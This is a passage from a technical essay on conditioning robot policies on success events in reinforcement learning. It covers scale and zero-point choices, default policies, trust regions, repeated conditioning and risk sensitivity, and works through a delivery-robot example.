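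In the other task, a runner had to reach a position. Its closest approach was 0.97 under ANY and 2.01 under ALL. But its average distance under ALL was 1.33, and the closest approach can't be greater than the average distance. Fu and colleagues don't explain this, so the comparison is hard to use. When they learned the event probabilities from examples, the choice of query made little difference to the final distance, which was 0.64 under ALL and 0.62 under ANY for a crawling robot, and 0.20 under ALL and 0.23 under ANY in a maze.

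ANY also needs better calibrated probabilities than a single event does. If every per-step probability is wrong by the same factor, the error cancels under ALL as long as every action leads to the same number of steps. Under ANY, two chances p and q combine into p + q − pq, and the error enters pq twice, so it doesn't cancel. This is why, in the previous section, probabilities that were too high made one try look better than two.

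Probabilities that are too low cause the opposite mistake. Suppose one action gives a single 90% chance of success and another gives two independent chances of 60% each. The first succeeds 90% of the time and the second 84%. If a predictor reports a tenth of every per-step probability, the computed chances of success become 9% and 11.6%, and the policy favours the wrong action. When the probabilities are very small, pq hardly matters, so ANY in effect ranks the actions by their expected number of successes, which is 0.9 for the first and 1.2 for the second.

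The recursion for ANY makes the agent seek the event even after it has happened. If the agent can see that it has succeeded, it can stop. Otherwise, Fu and colleagues show that the exact posterior depends on F, the probability that the event has already happened, and weights each action by F + (1 − F) β(s,a). If F is 0.5 and the two actions have β of 0.9 and 0.3, the weights are 0.95 and 0.65, and the odds drop from 3:1 to about 1.46:1. The odds move towards even because F adds the same amount to both weights.

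### Where zero lies

Adding a constant matters even more when the task has a numerical score and the designer has to turn it into a yes/no event. Russo describes a way to do this. Rescale the return Y so that it lies between 0 and 1, then label each trajectory a success with probability Y. An action's chance of success is then its expected return, so an agent that maximises one also maximises the other. Russo calls this label theoretically faithful. It is a straight-line lottery of the kind that passed the office's test. (Counting a trajectory as a success when its return exceeds a threshold also gives a yes/no event, but it changes the attitude to risk.)

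The idea is much older than soft reinforcement learning. Cooper (1988), in *A Method for Using Belief Networks as Influence Diagrams*, wanted to solve decision problems with software that could only calculate probabilities. His example has four outcomes with values of 4, −1, −3 and 7. He adds 3 to each and divides by 10 to get "success" probabilities of 0.7, 0.2, 0 and 1. Given the evidence in the example, one action has a 0.51 chance of success and the other 0.38, so he chooses the first.

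Cooper's choice of action doesn't depend on where he put zero on his scale. Adding 13 to each value and dividing by 20 would give success probabilities of 0.75 and 0.69, and the first action would still be chosen. But the position of zero would affect an agent that started with equal probabilities for the two actions, conditioned on success and then sampled its action. It would take the first action with probability 0.57 on Cooper's scale and 0.52 on the other.

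Shachter and Peot (1992), in *Decision Making Using Probabilistic Inference Methods*, use the same rescaling. They also show that some algorithms can skip it and work with "probabilities" that can be any real number. This is harmless because Shachter and Peot, too, are only looking for the best action.

Toussaint and Storkey (2006), in *Probabilistic Inference for Solving Discrete and Continuous State Markov Decision Processes*, extend the idea to tasks with no fixed end. They pick one moment at random, with each moment γ times as likely as the one before it, where γ is the discount factor, and ask whether the agent receives a yes/no reward then. The probability that it does is (1 − γ) times the expected discounted return. This is an AT query with a random time, and conditioning on receiving the reward gives each action a weight equal to its default probability times its ordinary value Q(s,a).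 They say yes/no rewards cover the general case "modulo rescaling". In their experiments they always took the action with the highest value, because this converges faster, so the zero point made no difference there either.

The choice of scale does affect a policy that samples. Suppose two actions have expected returns of 1 and 3. On a scale from 0 to 4, their chances of success are 1/4 and 3/4, so the odds of choosing the action with the higher return are 3 to 1. On a scale from −4 to 4, the chances are 5/8 and 7/8, and the odds fall to 7 to 5. The next table compares these odds with those from the exponential form, all in favour of the higher return.

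| Returns | Odds from the faithful label | Odds from the exponential at α=1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3, on a scale from 0 to 4 | 3 to 1 | 7.4 to 1 |
| Both multiplied by 2, on a scale from 0 to 8 | 3 to 1 | 54.6 to 1 |
| Both raised by 4, on a scale from 0 to 8 | 1.4 to 1 | 7.4 to 1 |

Bayes' rule compares probabilities by their ratio. In the faithful form, multiplying both returns by the same number leaves this ratio unchanged, but adding a number to both changes it. In the exponential form, the ratio depends on the difference between the returns, so adding a number to both has no effect, but multiplying both changes the ratio. Preferences among gambles determine neither a unit nor a zero for the returns, so a designer who starts from preferences alone has to choose a unit for the exponential form or a zero for the faithful one.

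Moving the zero point has an effect like changing the temperature. For returns of 1 and 3, the odds are 3 to 1 with zero at 0 and 7 to 5 with zero at −4. A soft policy gives the first odds at α = 1.82 and the second at α = 5.94, so lowering the zero point from 0 to −4 has the same effect on these two actions as more than tripling the temperature.

A designer has less freedom in choosing the zero than in choosing α, because a zero above the worst possible return would give some trajectories a negative probability of success. A rare disaster can therefore make the policy very random. If a delivery round could end in a collision with a return of −1,000, however rarely, the zero must be −1,000 or lower. Two actions with average returns of 1 and 3 then have odds of at best 1,001 to 1,003, so conditioning barely changes the default policy.

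Russo proves that conditioning on success can't lower the success rate. With a faithful label, it also can't lower the expected return, wherever the designer puts zero. For example, if the default policy is equally likely to get a return of 1 or 3, conditioning raises the average return from 2 to 2.5 when zero is set at a return of 0, and to 2.17 when it is set at −4.

Some returns have a natural zero. If the return is the number of parcels, out of four, that reach the office on time, someone can pick one of the four at random and check whether it arrived on time. An action that delivers one parcel on time succeeds a quarter of the time, one that delivers three succeeds three quarters of the time, and one that delivers none never succeeds. A return in dollars of profit has no such zero, so the designer has to decide which loss counts as complete failure.

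### The default policy

All the odds so far started from an even default. Conditioning multiplies the default odds by the likelihood ratio, and the event determines only that ratio. If the default takes the street on 20% of trips, the conditioned policy takes it on 43%. If the default takes it on 90%, the conditioned policy takes it on 96.4%, the same as when the default was even and three parcels had to arrive. So we can't tell from the policy alone whether the designer required three parcels or started with a default that already favored the street.

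Shachter and Peot choose the action that is most probable given success, so their method depends on giving every decision the same prior probability. If the prior were 20% street and 80% park, they would choose the park, even though the street is three times as likely to succeed. Cooper compares the chance of success given each action, so he can call the prior "not critical".

A default that gives every action equal probability depends on how the designer lists the actions, so it isn't neutral. Suppose the park has three paths, each with a 30% chance of success. If the designer lists the street and each path as separate actions, conditioning gives the street a probability of 0.5. If the designer lists the whole park as one action, the street's probability rises to 0.75.

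With an invented optimality variable, the default is not really a separate choice. Fu and colleagues, like Levine, fold an uneven default into the reward and then use a uniform one. We could do the same for the deliveries only by ignoring the office's records. A uniform default with success probabilities of 0.36 and 0.48 produces the same policy as the 20/80 default with 0.9 and 0.3, but parcels don't arrive at rates of 0.36 and 0.48. With a real event, the designer therefore has to state the default explicitly.

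The default also affects the event probabilities, because it determines what the robot does later. Suppose one route ends in a lobby with two doors, only one of which leads to the office, and another route succeeds 60% of the time whatever the robot does. If the default picks a door at random, the lobby route succeeds half the time, and conditioning gives the other route a probability of 0.545. If the default picks the right door 90% of the time, conditioning gives the lobby route a probability of 0.6.

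In either case, the conditioned policy never picks the wrong door, because no successful trip went that way. A robot following it would always succeed if it went through the lobby. But with the random default, the policy prefers the other route, because P(E|s,a) is the probability of success for a robot that goes back to the default after its first choice. Conditioning again, with the new policy as the default, would begin to correct this preference.

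Actions that the default rarely takes remain rare. Since no success probability can exceed 1, Bayes' rule gives

π+(a|s) ≤ π0(a|s) / P(E|s)

Suppose a tunnel always gets the parcel there on time, but the default uses it on only one trip in 10,000. With an overall success rate of 0.6, the conditioned policy uses it on one trip in 6,000. If the default never uses the tunnel, neither does the conditioned policy. A soft policy at a low enough temperature would take the tunnel most of the time, provided the default gives it some probability. Russo describes success conditioning as cautious partly for this reason.

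The default is often the policy that produced the data, so the successful trips already reflect it. Russo suggests that designers could add exploration while they collect data. This would help the robot learn about the tunnel, but it would also change the default. If a designer sends the robot through the tunnel on a tenth of its trips, splits the rest evenly between the street and the park, and then trains it to imitate the successes, it will use the tunnel on 16% of trips. To bring that back to one in 6,000, she would have to correct for how often she sent it there.

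## How random the resulting policy is

With an even default policy, the conditioned robot takes the street on 75% of trips. Its parcels arrive on time on 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 75% of trips; the two 75% figures match by coincidence. The on-time rate is 60% under the default policy and would be 90% if the robot always took the street. Conditioning therefore gains 15 of the 30 percentage points available.

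The robot keeps using the park because a quarter of the successful trips went that way. But a mixed policy's success rate is the average of its routes' success rates, so moving any trip from the park to the street would raise the policy's success rate.

Consider a default policy that chooses equally often between two actions with success probabilities p and q, where p is larger. Conditioning on success closes a fraction (p − q)/(p + q) of the gap in success probability between this policy and always taking the better action.

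| Success probabilities | Default | After conditioning | Best action only | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.001 | 0.4505 | 0.8990 | 0.900 | 99.8% |
| 0.9 and 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.9 | 50% |
| 0.09 and 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.075 | 0.09 | 50% |
| 0.505 and 0.495 | 0.5 | 0.50005 | 0.505 | 1% |
| 0.999 and 0.99 | 0.9945 | 0.99452 | 0.999 | 0.5% |

The fourth row is Russo's own example, a two-armed bandit, which is a single choice between two levers that succeed at random. The conditioned policy pulls the better arm 50.5% of the time, and more data would not change that. After 100,000 pulls of each arm, their observed success rates would differ by about 4.5 standard errors, so an experimenter would know which arm is better. But a single success would still be very weak evidence about which arm produced it. The bootstrap temperature described earlier, by contrast, falls towards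 zero as trials accumulate.

The last row matters more in practice. One action fails with probability 0.01 and the other with probability 0.001, but conditioning barely distinguishes them because Bayes' rule weights them by their probabilities of success, 0.99 and 0.999. A policy can therefore stay very random in a task where failures are rare but serious.

### Matching and maximising

Psychologists use the term probability matching for choosing each option in proportion to how often it is rewarded. The success-conditioned policy does the same when the default policy is uniform. *Suboptimal and trait-like reinforcement learning strategies correlate with midbrain encoding* (2021) compares matching with maximising, or always choosing the best option, in a task where people choose between shapes. It proves that maximising earns more as long as the reward probabilities stay fixed. Its model of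 learners allows for anything between full matching and full maximising.

Matching is the best strategy in some other settings. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) considers a population of copies of an agent, in which a copy reproduces only if it takes the action that is currently rewarded. Every copy faces the same situation. If action A is rewarded in a share p of generations, and a share f of the copies take it, the population's long-run growth rate is a constant plus

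p log f + (1 − p) log(1 − f)

This is highest at f = p. With p = 0.75, a population that always took A would die out in the first generation that rewarded the other action.

The result depends on failure being fatal. Suppose instead that a copy that takes the wrong action leaves half as many offspring as one that takes the right action. Under the formula in *Alignment by Socialization*, it is then best for every copy to take A whenever p is at least 2/3, so at p = 0.75 the population should maximise. The office is closer to this case. It loses one delivery when a parcel is late, and it cares about the average over many trips, so the growth argument gives it no reason to send robots through the park.

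### What conditioning optimises

Russo asks what problem the conditioned policy does solve, if it doesn't maximise success. The answer is a trust-region problem, which means finding the best improvement available without moving too far from the old policy. Distance here is the chi-squared divergence:

χ²(π‖π0) = Σ (π(a|s) − π0(a|s))² / π0(a|s)

The allowed distance is what Russo calls the action-influence. It is the variance of the success probability across the default's actions, divided by the square of the mean. It is zero if every action succeeds equally often or if the default always takes the same action.

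To prove this for a single decision, let x be the relative change in an action's probability, π/π0 − 1, and let y be its relative advantage, A/V. The relative improvement in success is the mean of xy, the chi-squared divergence is the mean of x², and the action-influence is the mean of y², with all means taken over the default. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the mean of xy can't exceed the square root of the product of the means of x² and y². Since the constraint keeps the mean of x² at or below the mean of y², the improvement can't exceed the mean of y². Setting x equal to y reaches that limit and gives π = π0(1 + A/V), which is the conditioned policy.

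It follows that relative improvement, policy change and action-influence are all equal. For the street and the park:

Relative improvement: (0.75 − 0.60) / 0.60 = 0.25

Policy change: 0.25²/0.5 + 0.25²/0.5 = 0.25

Action-influence: (0.3/0.6)² = 0.25

In the two-armed bandit, all three are 0.0001.

This identity is closely related to a result the biologist Ronald Fisher stated in 1930, that a population's fitness increases at a rate equal to its genetic variance in fitness. The simplest model of selection multiplies each type's share of the population by its fitness and divides by the mean fitness. *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference* (2026) describes how this matches Bayes' rule, with fitness as the likelihood and mean fitness as P(E). When fitnesses are constant, one generation in this model raises mean fitness by the variance divided by the mean. For the two routes that is 0.09/0.6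 = 0.15, the gain from 0.60 to 0.75.

Fisher's claim runs into trouble when fitnesses change, and *The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection* (2021) concludes that variance in fitness causes change but may not cause progress. In a task with several steps, an action's success probability also changes when the robot's later behaviour does. But here it can only rise. Russo proves that at every state the relative gain in success is at least the action-influence there, since conditioning the later choices as well never hurts. (The corollary states a strict increase overall, but the proof gives only that success doesn't fall. If all actions succeed equally often, nothing changes.)

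With several states, Russo's theorem concerns a first-order estimate of the improvement, which assumes that the new policy visits each state as often as the old one did. In the earlier choice between the two-door lobby and the route that succeeds 60% of the time, a default that picks everything at random succeeds on 55% of trips. The first-order estimate of the relative gain is 46%. The actual gain is 42%, which raises the success rate to 78%, because the conditioned robot enters the lobby slightly less often than the default did. A designer can still use the estimate to predict roughly how much a new policy will gain before running it, because computing the policy change requires only the two policies and successful trips already on record.

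Russo stresses that the data determine the size of the trust region, whereas in other methods the user chooses it. That is correct, but it doesn't show that the size is a good one. In the delivery problem, a chi-squared budget of 1 would let the robot take the street every time, while the budget of 0.25 limits it to 75% of the time. The theorem describes the budget that results from Bayes' rule, but gives no reason to prefer 0.25 to 1.

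### Rare actions

The chi-squared divergence and KL(π‖π0) both penalise shifting probability to rare actions, but chi-squared does so much more heavily. Suppose the default policy π0 gives three actions probabilities of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, as in one of Russo's illustrations. Putting all the probability on the first action gives a chi-squared divergence of 1.04 and a KL divergence of 0.71 nats. Putting it all on the third gives 49 and 3.91 nats. Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a standard algorithm, instead limits KL(π0‖π), which is infinite if the new policy drops any action that the old one took. TRPO therefore forces the policy to stay random, whereas a chi-squared limit allows it to settle on one common action.

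Russo works out how much probability a rare action can receive under a fixed limit ε. If its default probability is δ, the most it can get shrinks like √δ under chi-squared and only like 1/log(1/δ) under KL(π‖π0). With ε = 0.25:

| Default probability | Most allowed by chi-squared | Most allowed by KL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.51% | 4.8% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.05% | 2.7% |

An ε of 0.25 allows a different amount of change under each measure, so comparing values within a column is more meaningful than comparing across columns. Making the action 100 times rarer cuts the chi-squared maximum by a factor of ten, but the KL maximum by slightly less than half. The conditioned policy usually stays well below even the chi-squared maximum. For example, use of the always-successful tunnel rose only from one trip in 10,000 to one in 6,000.

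### The probability of the event limits the change

A simple calculation bounds how far conditioning can move behaviour in nats. Bayes' rule for whole trajectories is

P(τ|E) = P0(τ) P(E|τ) / P(E)

Dividing by P0(τ), taking logs and averaging over the conditioned trajectories gives

KL(P(τ|E)‖P0(τ)) = −log P(E) + average of log P(E|τ)

The last term can't be positive because no probability exceeds 1, so the divergence is at most −log P(E). The two are equal when the trajectory includes the outcome, because P(E|τ) is then always 0 or 1. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) proves the equality for language-model responses that are either right or wrong.

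The limit is 0.51 nats if deliveries succeed 60% of the time, 4.6 nats at 1%, and 0.01 nats at 99%. Much of the movement may not come from the robot's choices. Of the 0.51 nats for the street and the park, 0.13 comes from the shift towards the street. The other 0.38 comes from knowing that the trip turned out well, an outcome the robot can't choose.

The same argument applies at each state, so the policy there can't diverge from the default by more than −log P(E|s). But the limit for whole trajectories applies only to the conditioned distribution, and a robot that runs π+ in a world with some chance in it can exceed that limit. Suppose half of all trips meet an open door and succeed. The rest meet a keypad with 100 possible codes, one of them right, and the default types a code at random. Then P(E) is 0.505 and the limit is 0.68 nats. Only one successful trip in 101 passed the keypad, so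 the keypad adds little to the conditioned distribution's divergence. But when the robot runs the conditioned policy, it meets the keypad on half its trips and types the right code every time. It diverges from the default by 4.6 nats on each of those trips, or 2.3 on average over all trips. Russo warns against confusing the states on successful trajectories with the states that the conditioned policy will visit.

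Conditioning on the optimality variable obeys the same inequality, with P(O=1) in place of P(E). The difference is that the modeller chooses P(O=1) by choosing α. With rewards of 0 and −1 and an even default:

| Temperature α | P(O=1) | Limit, −log P(O=1) | Actual movement of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.952 | 0.049 nats | 0.001 nats |
| 1 | 0.684 | 0.380 nats | 0.111 nats |
| 0.1 | 0.500 | 0.693 nats | 0.693 nats |

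Subtracting another 1 from both rewards would divide P(O=1) by e^(1/α) and raise the limit by 1/α nats, but leave the policy unchanged. The limit from a real event can't shift this way, because the office's records fix P(E) at 0.6.

### Conditioning repeatedly

A designer can treat the conditioned policy as a new default, collect new trips and condition again. In a single decision, the success probabilities stay the same, so k rounds give the same policy as requiring k successes. The robot takes the street with probability 0.90 after two rounds and 0.964 after three. Each round applies Bayes' rule correctly to the default it started from, but the event doesn't determine how many rounds to run, so choosing that number is another way to choose a temperature.

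In a longer task, the success probabilities have to be recomputed each round because the robot's later behaviour has changed. The table shows how much this affects the probability that the robot chooses the lobby. It gives that probability first with recomputed success probabilities, then with the original ones of 0.5 and 0.6 multiplied in again every round.

| Rounds | Recomputed each round | Original probabilities reused |
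|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.455 | 0.455 |
| 2 | 0.581 | 0.410 |
| 3 | 0.698 | 0.367 |
| 10 | 0.988 | 0.139 |

The lobby route always succeeds after the first round, so a designer who keeps using the old figure of 0.5 steers the robot away from the better route.

Russo left open whether repeated conditioning reaches the best policy. *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* (Brun and Sun, 2026) proves that, under mild conditions, it reaches the best policy that uses only actions the original default sometimes takes. The proof rests on a formula for the policy after k rounds, in which each action's default probability is multiplied by the action's value in every earlier round and then normalised. If one action stayed better than the rest, its product would eventually outweigh the others, so its probability could not stay low. *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global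 Optimum* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2021) had already proved convergence for an older algorithm that makes the same update, assuming that all rewards are positive and the default tries every action.

The policy approaches a deterministic one if each state has a single best action, but it can keep mixing actions that are exactly tied for best. In a single decision, tied actions keep the relative odds they had under the default policy, however many rounds the designer runs.

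Near ties make progress slow. The delivery robot takes the street 99% of the time after five rounds, but it takes 230 rounds to choose the better arm of Russo's bandit that often. For tasks with many steps and a discount factor, Brun and Sun prove that the number of rounds needed to come within ε of the best value grows no faster than (1/ε)^p, where p depends on the task. This guarantee can be extremely weak. With a discount factor of 0.9, and a best initial action worth at least half the maximum in every state, their formula gives p of about 98. They note that this is a worst case and typical tasks may go faster. Standard planning methods need only about log(1/ε) steps, but they have to know or estimate the values of all the actions.

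Progress can also stop completely. Conditioning never gives probability to an action that had none, so a deterministic policy maps to itself however bad it is, as Štrupl and colleagues note. With exact calculations, any action the default supports keeps some probability if it has some chance of success, but with finite data its probability can fall to zero. If a designer keeps 100 successful trips and copies their proportions exactly, an action that should make up 1% of successes will be missing from the sample 37% of the time, and further conditioning cannot restore it.

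Sampling can remove variety even when no action is better than another. If two routes are equally good and the designer copies the proportions among ten successes each round, the chance that two trips use different routes falls by a tenth per round on average, until only one route is left. Huang and colleagues prove more generally that, under a condition on the shape of the entropy function, sampling noise lowers the expected entropy even if the average update is zero. This may be part of why language models lose diversity in training. In evolution, mutation reintroduces lost variants. *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning* (2025) does something similar for a related method by mixing every updated policy with a uniform one, which makes some actions random.

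The guarantees also require the event to stay the same. Some methods relabel each trajectory with whatever it achieved, so if a robot sent to the kitchen ends up at the office, the trip counts as a success at reaching the office. The robot then imitates actions it took while following other instructions. Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022), in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, show that this imitation need not improve the policy, though a modified version does under some assumptions. *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets* (2022) gives an example in which repeated relabelling settles on a policy that isn't optimal. The paper attributes this to the relabelling and notes that the problem disappears in deterministic environments.

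### Policy gradient as small steps of conditioning

Ordinary reinforcement learning with a yes/no reward is closely related to repeated conditioning. Policy-gradient methods change a policy's parameters in small steps, in the direction that raises the expected reward. REINFORCE, the simplest of these methods, collects new trajectories after every step. Russo proves that REINFORCE moves the policy in the same direction as training it to imitate its own successes, with the two gradients differing only by a positive factor of 1/P(E).

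To check this on the deliveries, let θ be the log-odds of taking the street, starting at 0. At that point, the success rate rises by 0.5 × 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.3) = 0.15 per unit of θ. Dividing by the success rate of 0.6 gives 0.25. The slope for imitating successes is the probability of the street given success minus its current probability, 0.75 − 0.5, which is also 0.25.

If the designer takes many steps on one batch of successes, the policy approaches π+. If she takes one step and then collects new trips, she is running REINFORCE. Like repeated conditioning, REINFORCE has no temperature in its formula, and the policy becomes less random the longer she trains. *Learning and Planning in Complex Action Spaces* (2021) contrasts policy gradient, whose implicit target is proportional to π × Q, with MPO, whose target has the familiar exponential with a temperature.

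The factor of 1/P(E) matters when one policy has to handle several tasks. At the distant office, where the routes succeed 9% and 3% of the time, the policy-gradient slope is 0.015, a tenth of its earlier value. The slope for imitating successes is still 0.25, so conditioning gives hard tasks more weight. Huang and colleagues note that policy gradient raises the average success rate, while imitating successes raises the average logarithm of the success rate.

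All this assumes that the policy class can represent the target policy. *An operator view of policy gradient methods* (2020) separates finding a better policy from approximating it with one the class can represent, and warns that performance may not improve if the approximation is poor.

### Whether the randomness is a fault

In the delivery example, proportional choice makes 15 more parcels in every 100 late than always taking the street. With two actions and an even default, the loss can't exceed 17.2 percentage points, so this is close to the worst case. With more actions, the loss can be far larger. If one action out of 100 always succeeds and the others succeed 10% of the time, a uniform default succeeds on 10.9% of attempts, and conditioning raises this only to 18.3%. A designer who has calibrated success probabilities can tell which action is best and could always choose it.

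Those who defend the randomness mostly value it as caution. Russo points out that when conditioning fails, the failure is easy to see because the policy hardly changes. Brun and Sun add that small changes keep learning stable, and that a policy that still tries every action keeps collecting the data needed to evaluate those actions. A robot that always takes the street would never find out that the park path had been repaired. Brun and Sun also mention uses, such as generating text, where people want varied output for its own sake.

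Caution helps most when the event leaves out something that matters. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, presents Jessica Taylor's work on "quantilizers", which choose at random from the top fraction of a default's actions instead of taking the best. Taylor's example is a system told to make money on the stock market, with no regard for whether it causes a crash. Success conditioning gives similar protection. In a single decision, it can raise the average of any harm that depends on the action by at most a factor of 1/P(E), the same cap that applied to the tunnel. At the near office this factor is 1.67. A robot that always takes the action most likely to succeed could make, on every trip, a harmful choice that the default makes once in 10,000 trips.

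The protection depends on how safe the default is and how often the task succeeds, not on how dangerous the task is. At a success rate of 1%, a harmful action could become 100 times as common. Repeated conditioning weakens the protection further because the factors multiply. Two rounds on the deliveries allow an action to become 1/(0.6 × 0.75), or about 2.2, times as common, and enough rounds allow almost anything the default ever does to become common. The randomness can also reduce success without making the policy more cautious. If the park and the street are equally safe and the office only wants parcels on time, the trips through the park don't make anyone safer.

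## The attitude to risk

Suppose a robot has two parcels for an office, and the reward is the number that arrive. It can take a narrow path, where it can carry only one parcel but always delivers it, or take both parcels to a drawbridge that is down half the time. If the bridge is up, neither parcel arrives. The path gives a sure reward of 1, and the bridge gives 0 or 2 with equal chances. Both average one parcel, so an office that cares only about the average has no reason to prefer either.

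With an even default policy, a robot conditioned on the optimality variable O favours the bridge at every temperature, and more strongly as the temperature falls.

### One number with two jobs

The recursion in the first section assumed that each action has exactly one result. If an action can lead to several states, the probability that O=1 from now to the end is an average over them:

β(s,a) = exp(r(s,a)/α) × Σ p(s′|s,a) β(s′)

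With Q(s,a) = α log β(s,a) and V(s) = α log β(s), as before, taking logs gives

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + α log E[exp(V(s′)/α)]

At α=1 this is Levine's Q = r + log E[exp V]. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses the average E[V(s′)] instead of the log term. The exponential gives high values more influence than low ones, so one very good outcome can outweigh several bad ones that are more likely.

For a single choice with a random reward R, the value of an action is

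α log E[exp(R/α)]

An action's certainty equivalent is the sure reward that would get the same weight. It is a form of what economists call entropic risk. When the temperature α is large compared with the spread of the reward R, the certainty equivalent is roughly the mean of R plus its variance divided by 2α, so variance counts in the action's favour.

The path has weight exp(1/α) and the bridge has weight (1 + exp(2/α))/2. The bridge's weight divided by the path's is (exp(1/α) + exp(−1/α))/2 = cosh(1/α), which is always above 1.

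| Temperature α | Certainty equivalent of the bridge | Mean + variance/(2α) | Odds, bridge to path | Probability of the bridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.050 | 1.05 | 1.005 to 1 | 0.501 |
| 1 | 1.434 | 1.5 | 1.543 to 1 | 0.607 |
| 0.1 | 1.931 | 6 | 11,013 to 1 | 0.9999 |

(The approximation breaks down in the last row, where it exceeds the largest possible reward.)

In the first section, lowering the temperature made the policy less random by magnifying a difference in reward between two actions. Here the average rewards are equal, but the temperature creates a difference by raising the bridge's value above its average, and then magnifies it. Lowering α to make a robot more decisive therefore also makes it more reckless.

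This can make the policy much worse. Suppose the bridge is down 1% of the time, so taking it delivers 0.02 parcels on average. Lowering α from 10 to 1 reduces the probability that the robot takes the bridge from 0.476 to 0.281, which is an improvement. But below α=0.218 the robot favours the bridge, and at α=0.1 takes it 99.5% of the time. As α goes to zero, the policy approaches one that picks the action with the best possible outcome, however unlikely. So the remark that a soft policy approaches the standard solution in this limit does not hold for exact conditioning when the dynamics are random.

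Levine traces the problem to how the posterior changes the dynamics. In the example of the bridge that is down half the time, Bayes' rule at α=1 gives a probability of 0.881 that the bridge was down, given that O=1 and that the robot took the bridge. That is a reasonable inference about the past, but the policy in effect treats it as a forecast, even though the real bridge will still be down only half the time. The policy acts as if the robot could make the bridge more likely to be down, with a penalty of α per nat of divergence from the true odds. At a probability of 0.881, the robot would deliver 1.762 parcels on average. Subtracting the penalty of 0.328 gives 1.434, the certainty equivalent in the table.

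### Holding the dynamics fixed

Levine's remedy is the variational version mentioned in the first section, the closest match to the posterior that keeps the true dynamics. The recursion becomes

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + E[V(s′)]

and V keeps its soft form. The path and the bridge now both have a value of 1, so the policy takes each with probability 0.5 at every α. If the bridge is down 1% of the time, the robot prefers the path, by 2.7 to 1 at α=1 and about 18,000 to 1 at α=0.1. The temperature is back to doing one job.

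The drawback is that the variational policy is no longer a posterior. The bell from an earlier section rings with probability exp((R − 2)/α) after a reward of R. At α=1, 1,000 trips along the path produce about 368 rings. Of 1,000 trips to the bridge, the 500 that succeed all ring the bell, and about 68 of the 500 failures do too. The bridge therefore accounts for 568 of 936 rings, so the probability that the robot took the bridge, given that the bell rang, is 0.607 rather than the 0.5 that the variational policy assigns.

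The variational recursion also breaks the rule that the chance of a ring after an action is the average of its chances after the action's possible results. For the bridge, those chances are 1 and 0.135, so the average is 0.568. Averaging V averages the logarithms of these chances, which gives their geometric mean, 0.368, the same value as for the path.

This matters more at low temperatures. The best permitted trajectories diverge from the posterior by 0.24 nats at α=1, but by 8.6 nats at α=0.1. Levine calls the correction a little unsatisfying because it departs from the convenient framework of probabilistic models. It is still the right choice if the designer wants a high average reward, since O was introduced only to derive a policy.

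### A separate setting for risk

Some designers want a robot that avoids risk, or one that seeks it in moderation. Ito and Kashima (2024), in *Risk-Sensitive Control as Inference with Rényi Divergence*, keep the dynamics fixed but replace the KL divergence with a family of measures that includes it:

D(p‖q) = (1/η) log E[(p/q)^η]

where the average is over p, and the KL divergence is the limit as η goes to zero. They prove that minimising this divergence from the posterior gives a soft policy again. In terms of rewards, and at α=1, its recursion is

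Q(s,a) = r(s,a) − (1/η) log E[exp(−η V(s′))]

The last part is roughly the mean of V minus η/2 times its variance, so a positive η makes the robot avoid risk and a negative one makes it seek risk.

| η | Certainty equivalent of the bridge | Probability of the bridge at α=1 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 (limit) | 1.434 | 0.607 |
| 0 (limit) | 1 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.566 | 0.393 |
| 5 | 0.139 | 0.297 |

The exact posterior is the limit as η falls to −1, and the usual variational version is the limit as η approaches 0. Ito and Kashima note that nobody had identified what the exact posterior optimises when the dynamics are random. They conclude that it solves a risk-seeking control problem at the extreme end of this family.

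They also prove that η makes no difference when the dynamics are deterministic. The quantity whose risk counts here is the reward minus the log-probability of the actions taken. Under the soft policy this quantity is the same on every run, so there is no risk to seek or avoid, even though the policy is random and its reward varies. In the first section's choice between rewards of 1 and 0, the policy at α=1 takes the better action with probability 0.731. The better action scores 1 − log 0.731 = 1.313, and the worse one scores 0 − log 0.269 = 1.313.

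A separate η doesn't free the attitude to risk from the temperature altogether. Kataoka, Teranishi and Fujisaki (2026), in *Equivalence Between Continuous-Time Risk-Sensitive Control and Rényi Divergence Minimization*, extend the result to systems that move continuously under random disturbances. Their cost is roughly the mean plus θ/2 times the variance, and

θ = (order − 1)/λ

where the order is 1 + η in the notation above and λ plays the part of α. Suppose a designer fixes the order at 0.5 and lowers λ from 1 to 0.1. Then θ goes from −0.5 to −5, and the controller becomes ten times as fond of variance. To keep θ where it was, she would have to raise the order to 0.95. The order also appears in the cost of control, which is proportional to λ/order, so she can't set the attitude to risk and leave the rest of the problem alone. The theorem assumes that control and noise act on the system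 through the same channels. Kataoka and colleagues prove the equivalence but do not test a controller built on it.

Preferences can reveal θ but not α. Suppose the reward is in dollars, and the office values a coin flip between $0 and $2 the same as a sure 57 cents. If its attitude to risk has this exponential form, θ is about 1 per dollar. If the rewards are already von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, the office is by definition indifferent between a sure 1 and a coin flip between 0 and 2, so the correct θ is zero. Exact conditioning sets θ to −1/α whatever the office prefers.

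### What a real event does with risk

When a real success event E replaces O, the average over possible next states is the action's actual chance of success. An action that leads with equal probability to a 90% or a 10% chance of success counts the same as one that leads to a sure 50% chance. So conditioning on a real event does not make the robot seek risk in its chance of success.

The variational version does harm when success is a real event with calibrated probabilities, where it has nothing to correct. Suppose one route is equally likely to lead to a 90% or a 10% chance of success, and another always leads to a 40% chance. The first route is better because it succeeds 50% of the time overall, and conditioning favours it by 5 to 4. The variational version takes the geometric mean of 90% and 10%, which is 30%, and favours the second route by 4 to 3. If any outcome of a route makes success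 impossible, the logarithm of the success probability for that outcome is minus infinity, and the robot never takes that route, however good the other outcomes are.

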